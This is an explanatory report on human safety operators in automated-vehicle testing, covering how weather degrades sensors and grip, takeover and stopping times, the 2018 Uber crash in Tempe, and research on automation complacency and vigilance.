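Snow and ice can cause two opposite errors. The Ohio team had a human drive a van on a test track during a snowstorm, at under 45 mph, with the software running but not controlling the van. According to the State of Ohio, the software detected objects that did not exist in the cloud of snow thrown up by the vehicle ahead. If the ADS had been driving, it might have braked hard on a slippery road when there was nothing to avoid.

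The Iowa shuttle had the opposite problem on Drive 21, which began at dawn in rain, freezing rain and sleet. Ice built up on the roof lidar, and about three-quarters of the way through the drive, a large wedge straight ahead of the shuttle contained almost no lidar data. The software treated the gap as empty road. The operator and co-pilot could see oncoming vehicles that did not appear on the co-pilot's display.

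This is more dangerous than a dead sensor because most of the picture still looked right. The software still detected road signs and objects slightly to one side. A check that tested only whether the lidar was sending data would have passed.

A better check would distinguish an empty road from missing data. A lidar pointing along a clear road should receive echoes from the road surface. If the echoes disappear, ice may be blocking the beam, or water may be reflecting it away. In either case, the ADS has no evidence that the road is clear, so it should slow down and alert the operator.

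After Drive 21, the Iowa team decided that whenever ice might form, the operator and co-pilot would check the sensors at each stop. They would also leave the automation off if they saw any loss of perception. The second rule depends on someone comparing the display with the road, which is difficult for an operator who must also watch the road. This is one of the better arguments for the two-person crew that Carney describes.

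### What changes when the tyres lose grip?

An ADS with perfect sensors can still leave the road if it expects more grip than there is. The highest speed at which a vehicle can take a flat bend of radius r is

v = √(μgr)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of grip. Typical values are about 0.8 on dry asphalt, 0.25 on packed snow and 0.1 on ice. For a bend with a radius of 100 m, this gives 63 mph, 35 mph and 22 mph.

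The Ohio vans drove at the posted speed limit, which operators sometimes felt was too fast even without snow. An ADS that takes its speed from a map needs another way to detect that a bend is icy.

Grip is hard to measure before the vehicle needs it. At a steady speed on a straight road, the tyres use so little of the available grip that ice feels almost the same as dry asphalt. A driver can test the surface by braking gently, but in most test vehicles, touching the brake switches the ADS off, so an operator may have to take over to find out how slippery the road is. An operator whose hands hover near the wheel also can't feel the steering go light. The Iowa rules allowed operators to keep their hands on or near the wheel, and on a cold, wet road, they would feel more by holding it lightly.

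Taking over also requires tire grip. The earlier calculation of how far a steering fault could push a car sideways assumed that the operator could steer back with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s². Packed snow allows only about 2.5 m/s² and ice about 1 m/s², and braking at the same time leaves less grip for steering.

Carney and colleagues warn that taking over the Iowa shuttle with the steering wheel or brake requires a firm input, and that the controls may briefly seem to hold their position. If that resistance suddenly gives way, the operator's firm push can cause a skid. On a slippery road, the button on the steering wheel is safer if there is time to use it.

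Wind causes a smaller version of the same problem. Iowa operators took over twice to correct the steering in wind and twice because strong wind had pushed the shuttle over a lane boundary. If the ADS is steering into a crosswind, switching it off removes that correction, so the operator should be holding the wheel at the same angle before pressing the button. Otherwise, the shuttle will move sideways as soon as the motor disengages.

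### Why are weather limits so hard to apply?

Uber relied on its operators to apply its weather limits, which allowed wet roads but not heavy rain, snow or roads with accumulated snow. The software could compare the car's position with a map, but neither it nor the operator had an exact threshold for heavy rain.

Even a careful operator will find such a limit hard to apply. Rain that builds up over 20 minutes is never much worse than it was a minute before, and each uneventful minute makes the next one seem acceptable. Taking over may also mean abandoning the day's test, which gives the operator some reason to wait. By the time conditions are obviously bad, the operator may have to take over in a bend, on ice, with poor visibility.

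The operator's own view can also be misleading, so being able to see the road is a poor reason to leave the ADS on. Wipers and a heater can keep the windscreen clear while ice covers a sensor on the roof. In fog, as the calculation above shows, a person may see much further than the lidar can detect.

The Iowa team avoided some of these judgements by relying on decisions made by others, such as school closures. Under the policy Carney and colleagues describe, the shuttle did not run when schools along the route closed because of snow, ice or fog. If school buses had to keep to hard surfaces, the shuttle stayed off the gravel section. If extreme temperatures closed the schools, it could still run without passengers. The shuttle also did not run if a tornado warning was in effect anywhere on the route, or if radar showed approaching weather that could produce a tornado.

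These are good rules because a crew can't dispute them and the people who close schools have no stake in finishing the test. They are also crude, because schools announce closures for a whole day, while freezing rain can arrive in the middle of a drive. On weekends there may be no announcement, and 3 of the 18 drives were on a weekend. Drive 21 went ahead under a winter weather advisory.

A company can add limits that the crew can check on the road, such as a minimum visibility. On US freeways, the dashes between lanes normally repeat every 40 feet, so a co-driver who can see only eight of them knows that visibility is about 100 m. Other possible limits are the fastest wiper setting, or an outside temperature near freezing on a wet road. Software could enforce these last two by preventing the automation from engaging. It would sometimes do so when conditions were fine, but that seems a minor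 drawback for a prototype.

### A weather takeover, step by step

Suppose a shuttle with an operator and a co-driver is due to leave at 7 a.m. It is 35°F with light rain, and freezing rain is forecast for about 9.

The procedure starts at the briefing. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends reviewing the road conditions, the weather forecast and the known limitations of the ADS, and checking that the sensors are clean. The crew should also agree on the day's weather limits and on places to park. In this case, they decide to end automated driving if the temperature reaches 33°F while the road is wet, if any ice appears on the vehicle, or if the display does not show a vehicle they can both see.

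At 8:20 the thermometer shows 34°F, which is still within the limit, but the co-driver reads it out and starts comparing the display with the road more often. Other early signs are ice on the wiper arms or mirrors, and a road that looks wet although the tyres ahead are no longer throwing up spray. The Consortium's training is meant to prepare operators for this stage. It covers the weaknesses of each type of sensor, so that operators can adjust how far they trust the ADS as conditions change, and includes practice on a closed course with a degraded ADS.

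At 8:35 the temperature reaches 33°F. This is a good time to take over because nothing has gone wrong. The operator chooses a straight section well before the next bend or bridge, since bridges often freeze first. The operator holds the wheel at its current angle while pressing the disengage button, then gently applies the accelerator so the vehicle doesn't slow abruptly. The operator says aloud that they are driving, and the co-driver confirms that the display shows manual mode.

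The crew then has to decide whether to drive on, because taking over protects them from ADS errors but not from the ice. If the operator would be happy to drive an ordinary van on this road, they can continue slowly to the next planned stop. If not, they should leave the road at the first safe place, such as a car park. The shoulder is a worse choice, because other drivers may be sliding or unable to see.

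At the stop, the crew inspects and cleans the sensors. If they switch the ADS back on as soon as the temperature reaches 34°F, they could end up switching back and forth all morning. A stricter condition for re-engaging is better, such as half an hour above 37°F with no ice on the vehicle. The Consortium recommends repeating the pre-trip checks after any change to the crew, vehicle or trip, and a company could sensibly do the same after a marked change in the weather.

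The last step is the log entry. Carney and colleagues have the co-pilot record the temperature, precipitation, wind and any unexpected behaviour in a trip report. A useful entry for this takeover might read: "8:35, highway, straight, 48 mph. 33°F, light rain, road wet. Reached agreed limit. Button. No ADS error seen. Thin ice on front lidar at next stop, photo attached." Engineers can then replay the minutes before the takeover and look for signs that the lidar was already losing data. The Consortium also wants the briefing for each shift to cover environmental problems from the previous one.

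### How often does weather cause a takeover?

Weather matters more than the Iowa takeover counts suggest. Of the 171 takeovers that the operators there chose to make during the winter, Carney attributes 2 to an icy road and 4 to wind, or 3.5% in total.

The list gives the immediate reason for each takeover and has no category for a blocked sensor, so Drive 21, probably the most worrying weather event of the phase, barely affected the counts. Operators also avoided some weather takeovers by not engaging the ADS or by not setting out.

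The share of miles driven by the ADS is no better as a measure. On Drive 21 it was only 42%, but a route-planning fault also kept the ADS off for much of that drive. Snow was recorded on four other drives. One had the same planning fault, and on the other three the ADS drove 74% to 75% of the miles, as much as on the best days without snow. The snow may have been too light to matter, or operators may have been willing to leave the ADS on. When asked whether they were comfortable driving with snow on the road, operators gave answers ranging from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree".

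The Ohio figures provide even less evidence about weather. The vans recorded 726 disengagements in 331 runs, but the State of Ohio notes that most of the driving was in good weather.

Strict weather limits also leave a company with little evidence about the conditions its finished vehicles will have to handle. In Innovation Iowa's *The University of Iowa’s Driving Safety Research Institute research opens up autonomous* (2025), the institute's director, Daniel McGehee, argues that the future is "automated driving in crummy weather" and that the vehicles must be able to operate everywhere. Ohio's snowstorm test suggests a safer way to start, in which a human drives while the software only observes. Engineers can then find out what the sensors miss without relying on an operator to take over on ice.

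## How much time does a takeover need?

A vehicle needs far more distance to stop on snow than on dry asphalt, but the operator reacts no faster. A takeover that is early enough on dry asphalt can therefore be too late on snow.

A takeover lasts from when the operator notices the problem until the vehicle is back under steady control, but most researchers stop timing before then. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines takeover time as the interval between a takeover request and the driver's first deliberate input. Experiments usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%.

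A published takeover time of 2 seconds covers noticing, deciding and moving, but not slowing the car or steadying it. In some experiments in the review, the time drivers took to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between situations, so most of the variation in takeover time probably comes from noticing and deciding.

### How far does the vehicle travel?

If a vehicle is travelling at speed v, the brakes start to work after a time t, and they then slow it at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

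d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s (45 mph), with t = 1.5 seconds, this gives:

- on a dry road (a = 7 m/s²), 30 + 29 = 59 m
- on a wet road (a = 4 m/s²), 30 + 50 = 80 m
- on packed snow (a = 2.5 m/s²), 30 + 80 = 110 m

An operator who starts to react 59 m from a stopped car will just avoid it on the dry road. On snow, an operator who reacts the same way will hit the car at about 36 mph. To stop within 59 m on snow, the vehicle can be going no faster than 31 mph when the operator starts to react.

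The 1.5 seconds might consist of 0.6 seconds to notice the car, 0.4 to decide, 0.3 to move a foot and 0.2 for the brakes to respond. Holding a foot above the pedal could save perhaps 0.2 seconds, or 4 m. Looking away for one more second adds 20 m to the stopping distance on any surface.

The formula assumes the brakes reach full strength instantly. If their force builds up steadily over half a second, the vehicle travels about 5 m further. If the car ahead is moving at a steady speed, v is the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. An operator closing on that car at 10 m/s needs a gap of about 22 m on a dry road and 35 m on snow.

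### What have simulator studies measured?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of takeover times, drawn from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Almost all the studies used driving simulators, and only five used real cars. The collection contains 520 average takeover times, one for each group and situation. These averages have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

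The average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reuses the data, treats it as an outlier because no other average exceeded 8.7 seconds.

Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers vary much more than these averages do. In a simulator experiment by Eriksson and Stanton, 26 people aged 20 to 52 needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over at 70 mph in normal motorway conditions (Claims Journal, 2017). The slowest may have seen no reason to hurry, since nothing dangerous was happening.

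Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same experiments, which isolates the effect of each difference better than comparing separate experiments does.

| Difference between two conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, rather than alert | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task, rather than no task | +0.29 s |
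| Takeover request, rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, rather than by sight alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Still, the table suggests that an operator with empty hands and open eyes should be faster than most participants. Practice also seems to help, although some of the improvement may come from people expecting another takeover after they have just had one.

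The effect of age is less clear. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect, but Qin (2021), in *Preparing to Resume a Permissive Left-Turn Task*, names age as one of four main factors in a later analysis of takeover studies. In a small experiment described in Mineta Transportation Institute's *What Happens When Autonomous Vehicle Technology Fails?*, drivers aged 55 and over controlled the car's drift best. These findings give little basis for choosing operators by age.

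### Where does the seven-second figure come from?

The seven seconds often cited as the time the user of a Level 3 car needs to take over is actually a time budget. It runs from the takeover request until the car reaches the obstacle or other limit that prompted the request. The driver has to react and complete any manoeuvre within that time.

Liang and colleagues trace the common use of a 7-second time budget to experiments such as one by Gold and colleagues in 2013. At 120 km/h, drivers given 5 seconds to take over did so after 2.10 seconds on average, and those given 7 seconds did so after 2.89 seconds. Gold and colleagues recommended at least 7 seconds, although drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them. Zhang and colleagues summarise a 2015 review of eleven studies, which also concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver.

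The figure partly reflects which time budgets researchers chose to test. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not that it is enough. Liang and colleagues list eleven experiments as examples, with recommended budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested.

In these examples, drivers took over after 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended time budgets left them another 6 seconds. Most of the budget was therefore for what the driver does after the first input.

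UN rules for Level 3 lane-keeping systems require that drivers get 10 seconds to take over, according to Hua and colleagues. They report evidence that this is enough for a simple road blockage but may be too short for someone who is reading or using a tablet. They conclude that there is no universally accepted takeover time.

The seven-second figure is of little use to a test operator. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 140 m in seven seconds, and a car that cuts in may be only 20 m ahead. The company cannot guarantee a time budget for an error that the ADS does not detect, but it can give the operator more time by lowering the vehicle's speed and increasing its following distance.

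### How quickly do trained operators react?

Companies testing in California used to report how quickly their operators responded to alerts. According to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), these times are available only in the 2015–2017 reports. In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016) analysed the first reports, which cover September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact times. The other companies that reported times gave only upper limits, such as "less than one second".

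When the system failed, Google's operators took 0.83 seconds on average to react (165 failures, standard deviation 0.53 seconds), and Mercedes-Benz's operators took 0.84 seconds (487 failures, standard deviation 0.90 seconds). The wider spread at Mercedes-Benz suggests that slow reactions were more common there.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Reaction times tend to have a long upper tail, which a lognormal distribution often fits well. If m is the mean and s the standard deviation, 95% of times fall below

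m · exp(1.645σ − σ²/2), where σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²)

This gives 1.8 seconds for Google and 2.4 seconds for Mercedes-Benz. By the same estimate, about 3 in 100 Mercedes-Benz takeovers took longer than 3 seconds, which is how long the Uber operator took to respond to an alert 19 minutes before the Tempe crash. These figures could be off if the real distributions have a different shape.

The table applies the stopping formula at 20 m/s, assuming that the brakes act as soon as the operator takes over.

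| Time before braking | Dry road | Wet road | Packed snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 s (the average operator after an alert) | 45 m | 67 m | 97 m |
| 1.5 s | 59 m | 80 m | 110 m |
| 2.4 s (slower than 95% at Mercedes-Benz, estimated) | 77 m | 98 m | 128 m |

A company that plans for the average reaction would leave 45 m on a dry road, but a slow operator would need 32 m more. Planning for slow reactions makes more sense, because an operator may make hundreds of takeovers and a single late one could cause a crash.

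Later Californian figures vary more. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds.

The California times run only from the ADS's alert to the moment the operator assumed manual control. Dixit and colleagues note that they leave out the time needed to perceive the problem. They also leave out the time needed to steady the vehicle. Although the times look short beside the 1.13 seconds that *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* gives for an ordinary driver's braking reaction, these omissions limit the comparison.

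The data also cover a narrow range of conditions. Of the 652 system failures, 639 happened on streets and only 13 on highways. Weather caused only 10 of the takeovers with recorded times. These averaged 0.82 seconds, but 10 cases are too few to show that bad weather makes no difference. A literature review in *Modeling Driver Behavior during Automated Vehicle Platooning Failures* (McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues, 2021) lists adverse weather among the factors that lengthen takeover time.

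### How long does it take without an alert?

Operators learn from an alert that something is wrong and when to act. They also have to take over without one, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes. If the ADS has missed a pedestrian, the operator has to notice both the person and the lack of braking, and no log records when the operator noticed.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, drivers without a takeover request took 0.58 seconds longer to take over than drivers with one in the same experiment. The averages across all experiments misleadingly show the opposite, at 2.40 seconds without a request and 2.75 with one. This is probably because many experiments without requests involved Level 2 systems, whose drivers were supposed to be watching the road anyway.

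McDonald and colleagues tested the difference directly in a simulator. Their 64 participants, aged 19 to 65, followed one second behind another vehicle at 65 mph with Level 2 automation on. After 5 miles, the vehicle ahead either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Half the participants received an audible and visual alert, while the others received none. Each participant drove four times, with urgent and less urgent versions of both events.

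The median takeover took longer without an alert in every condition, but the difference was not statistically significant. Urgency affected takeover time much more than the alert did. McDonald and colleagues call these results a best case for failures without an alert, because they had told participants to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused.

These figures should also be read with caution because they exclude the worst failures, the 11 of 256 drives that ended in crashes. The hazard was also a large vehicle straight ahead, which is itself a kind of alert. An ADS that slowly drifts toward a cyclist gives the operator a much weaker signal.

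Test operators have some advantages over these participants. They often keep their hands and feet close to the controls, and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends that they rehearse failures on a closed course. Zhang and colleagues' analysis can't show how much a ready posture helps, because it excluded experiments that required a hand on the wheel.

Participants have the advantage of knowing that something will happen soon. Eriksson and Stanton's participants received a takeover request every 30 to 45 seconds, and McDonald and colleagues' participants drove for less than five minutes before each event. An operator may wait for days. Participants in a simulator are also in no danger, so they may respond less urgently or take risks that they would avoid on a road.

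Liang and colleagues suggest that takeover times measured in simulators may not apply on the road, because the times from real cars in California differ from those in a set of mostly simulated takeovers. But the Californian drivers were also trained and watching the road, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the simulator. Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in takeover time between simple and sophisticated simulators, but neither kind exposes drivers to the risk of injury in a crash.

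### What do drivers do with the brake, wheel and accelerator?

Recordings from ordinary roads avoid some of these problems. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, presented 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of production cars with Level 2 systems. Each 20-second recording combines video with data on the car's movement, the driver's inputs and the state of the automation. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another car, excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops such as those at red lights.

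Braking rises sharply around the moment of disengagement, peaks shortly afterwards and fades. Steering also peaks after disengagement, but stays high for several seconds while drivers correct their path. Accelerator use grows gradually. This is consistent with drivers getting back up to speed, although some may have been pressing the pedal to override the automation.

In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, drivers began to act before the system disengaged. The median gap across all these takeovers was only 0.08 seconds, and it partly reflects how each car detects an override. A test team that measures a takeover should still record both when the driver first acts and when the system disengages.

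Danger often increased after the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured this by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead at disengagement, time to collision reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

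This is not a reaction time, because many drivers were already braking. Braking needs time to change the relative speed of two vehicles. If s is the gap, c the closing speed, and b how much harder the rear car is slowing than the front one, the time to collision rises only when

b > c²/s

If a car is 30 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 3 seconds. Assuming that the car ahead keeps a steady speed, this time starts to rise immediately only if the driver brakes at more than 3.3 m/s². On packed snow, where the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s², the time to collision keeps falling for 1.2 seconds even if the driver brakes fully from the start. The driver can still avoid the collision, because the cars stop closing after 4 seconds, with 10 m between them.

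Wang and Zhou also fitted a formula to how drivers braked after taking over. In this example, with the rear car travelling at 20 m/s, the formula predicts braking of about 4.6 m/s². A dry road allows this, but it is more than the example's wet road allows and nearly double the limit on packed snow. An operator who brakes this hard out of habit on snow will have almost no grip left for steering.

When no alert sounded, drivers were more likely to take over if the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than the same formula predicted for a human driver. Drivers may have been noticing this difference, and test operators may use a similar cue. It would work less well if their ADS normally brakes later than a human would.

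These drivers were not trained test operators, and the recordings don't show when they first noticed a problem or whether the automation would have avoided a crash by itself. The recordings are still useful evidence of what happens after people take over unprompted in real traffic.

### Why does steady control take longer?

Even after the first correction has worked, the car may be too slow for the traffic, too close to a lane line or still turning. Wang and Zhou estimate that when the car was closing on another vehicle during a takeover, half the conflicts took more than 2.1 seconds to resolve and about a quarter took more than 5 seconds. They counted a conflict as resolved when, for at least one second, the time to collision had returned to its earlier level or the car had stopped closing.

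The driver first steers away from the hazard in one or more quick movements, then makes smaller corrections while watching the car's position in the lane. McDonald and colleagues' models explained 77% of the variation in the avoidance steering but only 32% in the corrections. The corrections are harder to predict, partly because they depend on how well the avoidance steering went.

Hua and colleagues cite a simulator study in which drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds to steady the car fully. They attribute the delay partly to disengagements happening at unpredictable times, which left drivers slow to refocus on the road. An operator who has been watching the road should recover control sooner, but the Californian times can't show how much sooner.

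Drivers can react quickly and still recover control poorly. McDonald and colleagues found in their review that a hands-free task had little or no effect on takeover time but led to more abrupt steering and more crashes. Shorter time budgets made drivers react faster but also brake and steer more sharply. In bad weather, drivers reacted more slowly, steered less steadily and crashed more often.

Test teams should therefore measure both the time to the operator's first input and the time the operator takes to return the vehicle to a steady speed and lane position. They should also choose test locations that leave room for that recovery. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 200 m in 10 seconds, so on a city street it may reach the next junction before the operator has steadied it.

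## Why do operators stop watching, and what prevents it?

Quick reactions don't help an operator who isn't looking at the road. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds. The lapse is unusually well documented because cameras and software recorded both the road and the operator.

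### The crash in Tempe

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. At 9:58 p.m. it was driving itself north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median at a place with no crosswalk. The road was dry and the street lights were on. NTSB investigators reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and video.

| Seconds before impact | ADS | Operator |
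|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Lidar classifies her as an unknown object that is standing still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Still looking down |
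| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages because the operator is steering | Starts to steer left |

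The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber was relying on its operators to cover a known gap in the software. The ADS never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its designers had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing that way. Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for such crossings.

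NTSB investigators who visited the crash site at night found that people could see much farther than the car's video suggests. In the video, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. But four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car slowly could see a colleague with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet (194 m) from the point of impact.

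The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 74 m from where it hit Herzberg. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. The distances suggest slightly longer, because full braking from the car's speed takes about 22 m, which leaves 52 m, or 2.6 seconds, to notice her and start braking. An operator who looks up only in the last second cannot stop in time.

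The operator also looked away at other times that evening. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, on the same section of Mill Avenue. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times.

Streaming service records show that a television programme was playing on the operator's account throughout the trip. According to a police report cited in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming 'The Voice' on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018), she looked up only 0.5 seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimates about 1 second, which would also have been too late.

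The operator told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet logged no interaction at that time. According to Gizmodo, her lawyers later said she was only listening to the programme and was checking work messages on another phone. If so, she was distracted partly by Uber's own messages, which a ban on personal phones would not have covered.

### What Uber had removed

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

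Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber then made logging easier with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Operators now had to look away from the road to log an event. They also no longer had a partner in the car, the person most likely to notice if they were on the phone.

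Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage unless someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber's rules allowed dismissal for this, but the company dismissed only nine of them and retrained the rest. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber could not produce records showing when it had checked for phone use.

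The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed footage of the Tempe operator before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times with the ADS on, had never received a reprimand, and had earned an award for her performance in late 2017.

Volvo later simulated the crash with the collision warning and emergency braking that Uber had switched off, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The systems would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. But when the British company Thatcham Research repeated the scenario on a track with a dummy, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

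Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash. When it resumed in December 2018, its cars drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and Volvo's braking system turned on. Uber had also removed the one-second delay from the ADS. A new camera system sounded a chime if the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to Aurora in 2020.

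### Who took the blame?

In March 2019, a county prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber but recommended that the police investigate the operator further (Fortune, 2019). Prosecutors then charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). The offence would become a misdemeanour if she met the terms of her probation (ABC15).

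Some human-factors specialists object to placing this much responsibility on the operator. Visual Expert, a site on human factors, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing how badly people supervise automation and then naming the operator's failure as the cause. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues more broadly that blame should take into account people's limited ability to stay vigilant.

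The criticism is fair when an operator tries to watch but loses focus, and weaker when the operator's phone was streaming a programme before the car reached a public road. Still, Uber had already caught 18 people breaking the phone ban, so it had good reason to expect another operator to do the same.

### Why does a better system get less attention?

Automation complacency is the decline in a person's monitoring of a system that rarely fails. It can develop even in people who know the system's limits, because in daily use each look away that ends safely makes the next one seem less risky. On the first lap, the Tempe operator looked down for 26.5 seconds, and the ADS kept driving without incident. A driver who did the same in an ordinary car would probably leave the lane.

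The NTSB cites evidence of complacency from simulated industrial plants, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail.

A related problem, vigilance decrement, affects people who are trying to watch. They become less able to detect rare events the longer they keep at it. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that supervising automation is typical of tasks that cause this, because drivers must wait a long time for rare, unpredictable hazards.

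Greenlee, Delucia and Newton (2024), in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*, asked participants to press a button whenever they saw a vehicle stopped dangerously in a lane, but not when they saw one stopped safely. Manual drivers performed about as well at the end as at the start. Drivers using partial automation gave more false alarms over time and became worse at telling dangerous vehicles from safe ones.

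This also happens on real roads. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, gave people a detection task while they drove four production cars. The drivers' performance on the task declined more steeply with the automation on.

Drivers may also give their spare attention to other things. In *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (2024), drivers recognised an average of 6 roadside billboards after driving with automation, compared with 4.4 after driving manually. They also rated the automated drive as less demanding, but too little mental workload can harm vigilance just as too much can (Vasta and Biondi, 2025).

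These findings may not fully apply to test vehicles. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the tasks that produced the classic vigilance decrement and those researchers use to study vigilance in driving. Test operators also have more reason to expect trouble than owners of production cars, at least in the first months of a programme.

Even if a better ADS makes people watch less, testing doesn't necessarily become more dangerous. Let f be the number of dangerous ADS errors per million miles, and m the share of them that the operator misses. The number of missed errors per million miles is

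f × m

Suppose that an early prototype makes 10,000 such errors per million miles and the operator misses one in 1,000, or 10 in total. A later version makes 100 errors over the same distance, but the operator is now used to uneventful drives and misses one in 20, or 5 in total. Testing is still safer with the improved ADS, even though the operator is 50 times more likely to miss each error. If the operator instead missed one in 5, 20 errors would be missed, and the better ADS would make testing more dangerous. A company can usually estimate f from its takeover records, but it seldom knows m.

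### Can an operator see the hazard and still not act?

Keeping an operator's eyes on the road solves only part of the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers had to supervise highly reliable automation. The main result comes from two of the experiments, in which 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an obstacle while looking at it.

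*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes these two experiments in detail and reanalyses how the drivers responded. Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car at up to 70 km/h on a track in Sweden. The Volvo seemed to drive itself, with a safety driver in the back seat. The researchers had told participants to supervise the car throughout and warned them that it might not handle objects in the lane. Participants who looked away too much received reminders.

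After 30 uneventful minutes, the car in front changed lanes and revealed either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag about 60 m ahead. Participants could have glimpsed it about 8 seconds earlier from the top of a rise. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning, and the driver had about 3 seconds to act.

All but one of the 76 participants kept their eyes on the road for the last 2 seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, about half never started to steer, a third never touched the wheel, and none braked. Afterwards, 95% of them said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

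Making people hold the wheel did not help them avoid a crash. Of the 30 participants who had to keep their hands on it, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. Holding the wheel did not make them steer earlier either. Pipkorn and colleagues note that it might help more if the car itself swerved or drifted.

Trust made a clearer difference. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust that the automation would handle the obstacle. None of the 26 with low trust crashed, and on average they steered earlier. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers. Those who avoided the obstacle may have remembered having more doubts than they actually had.

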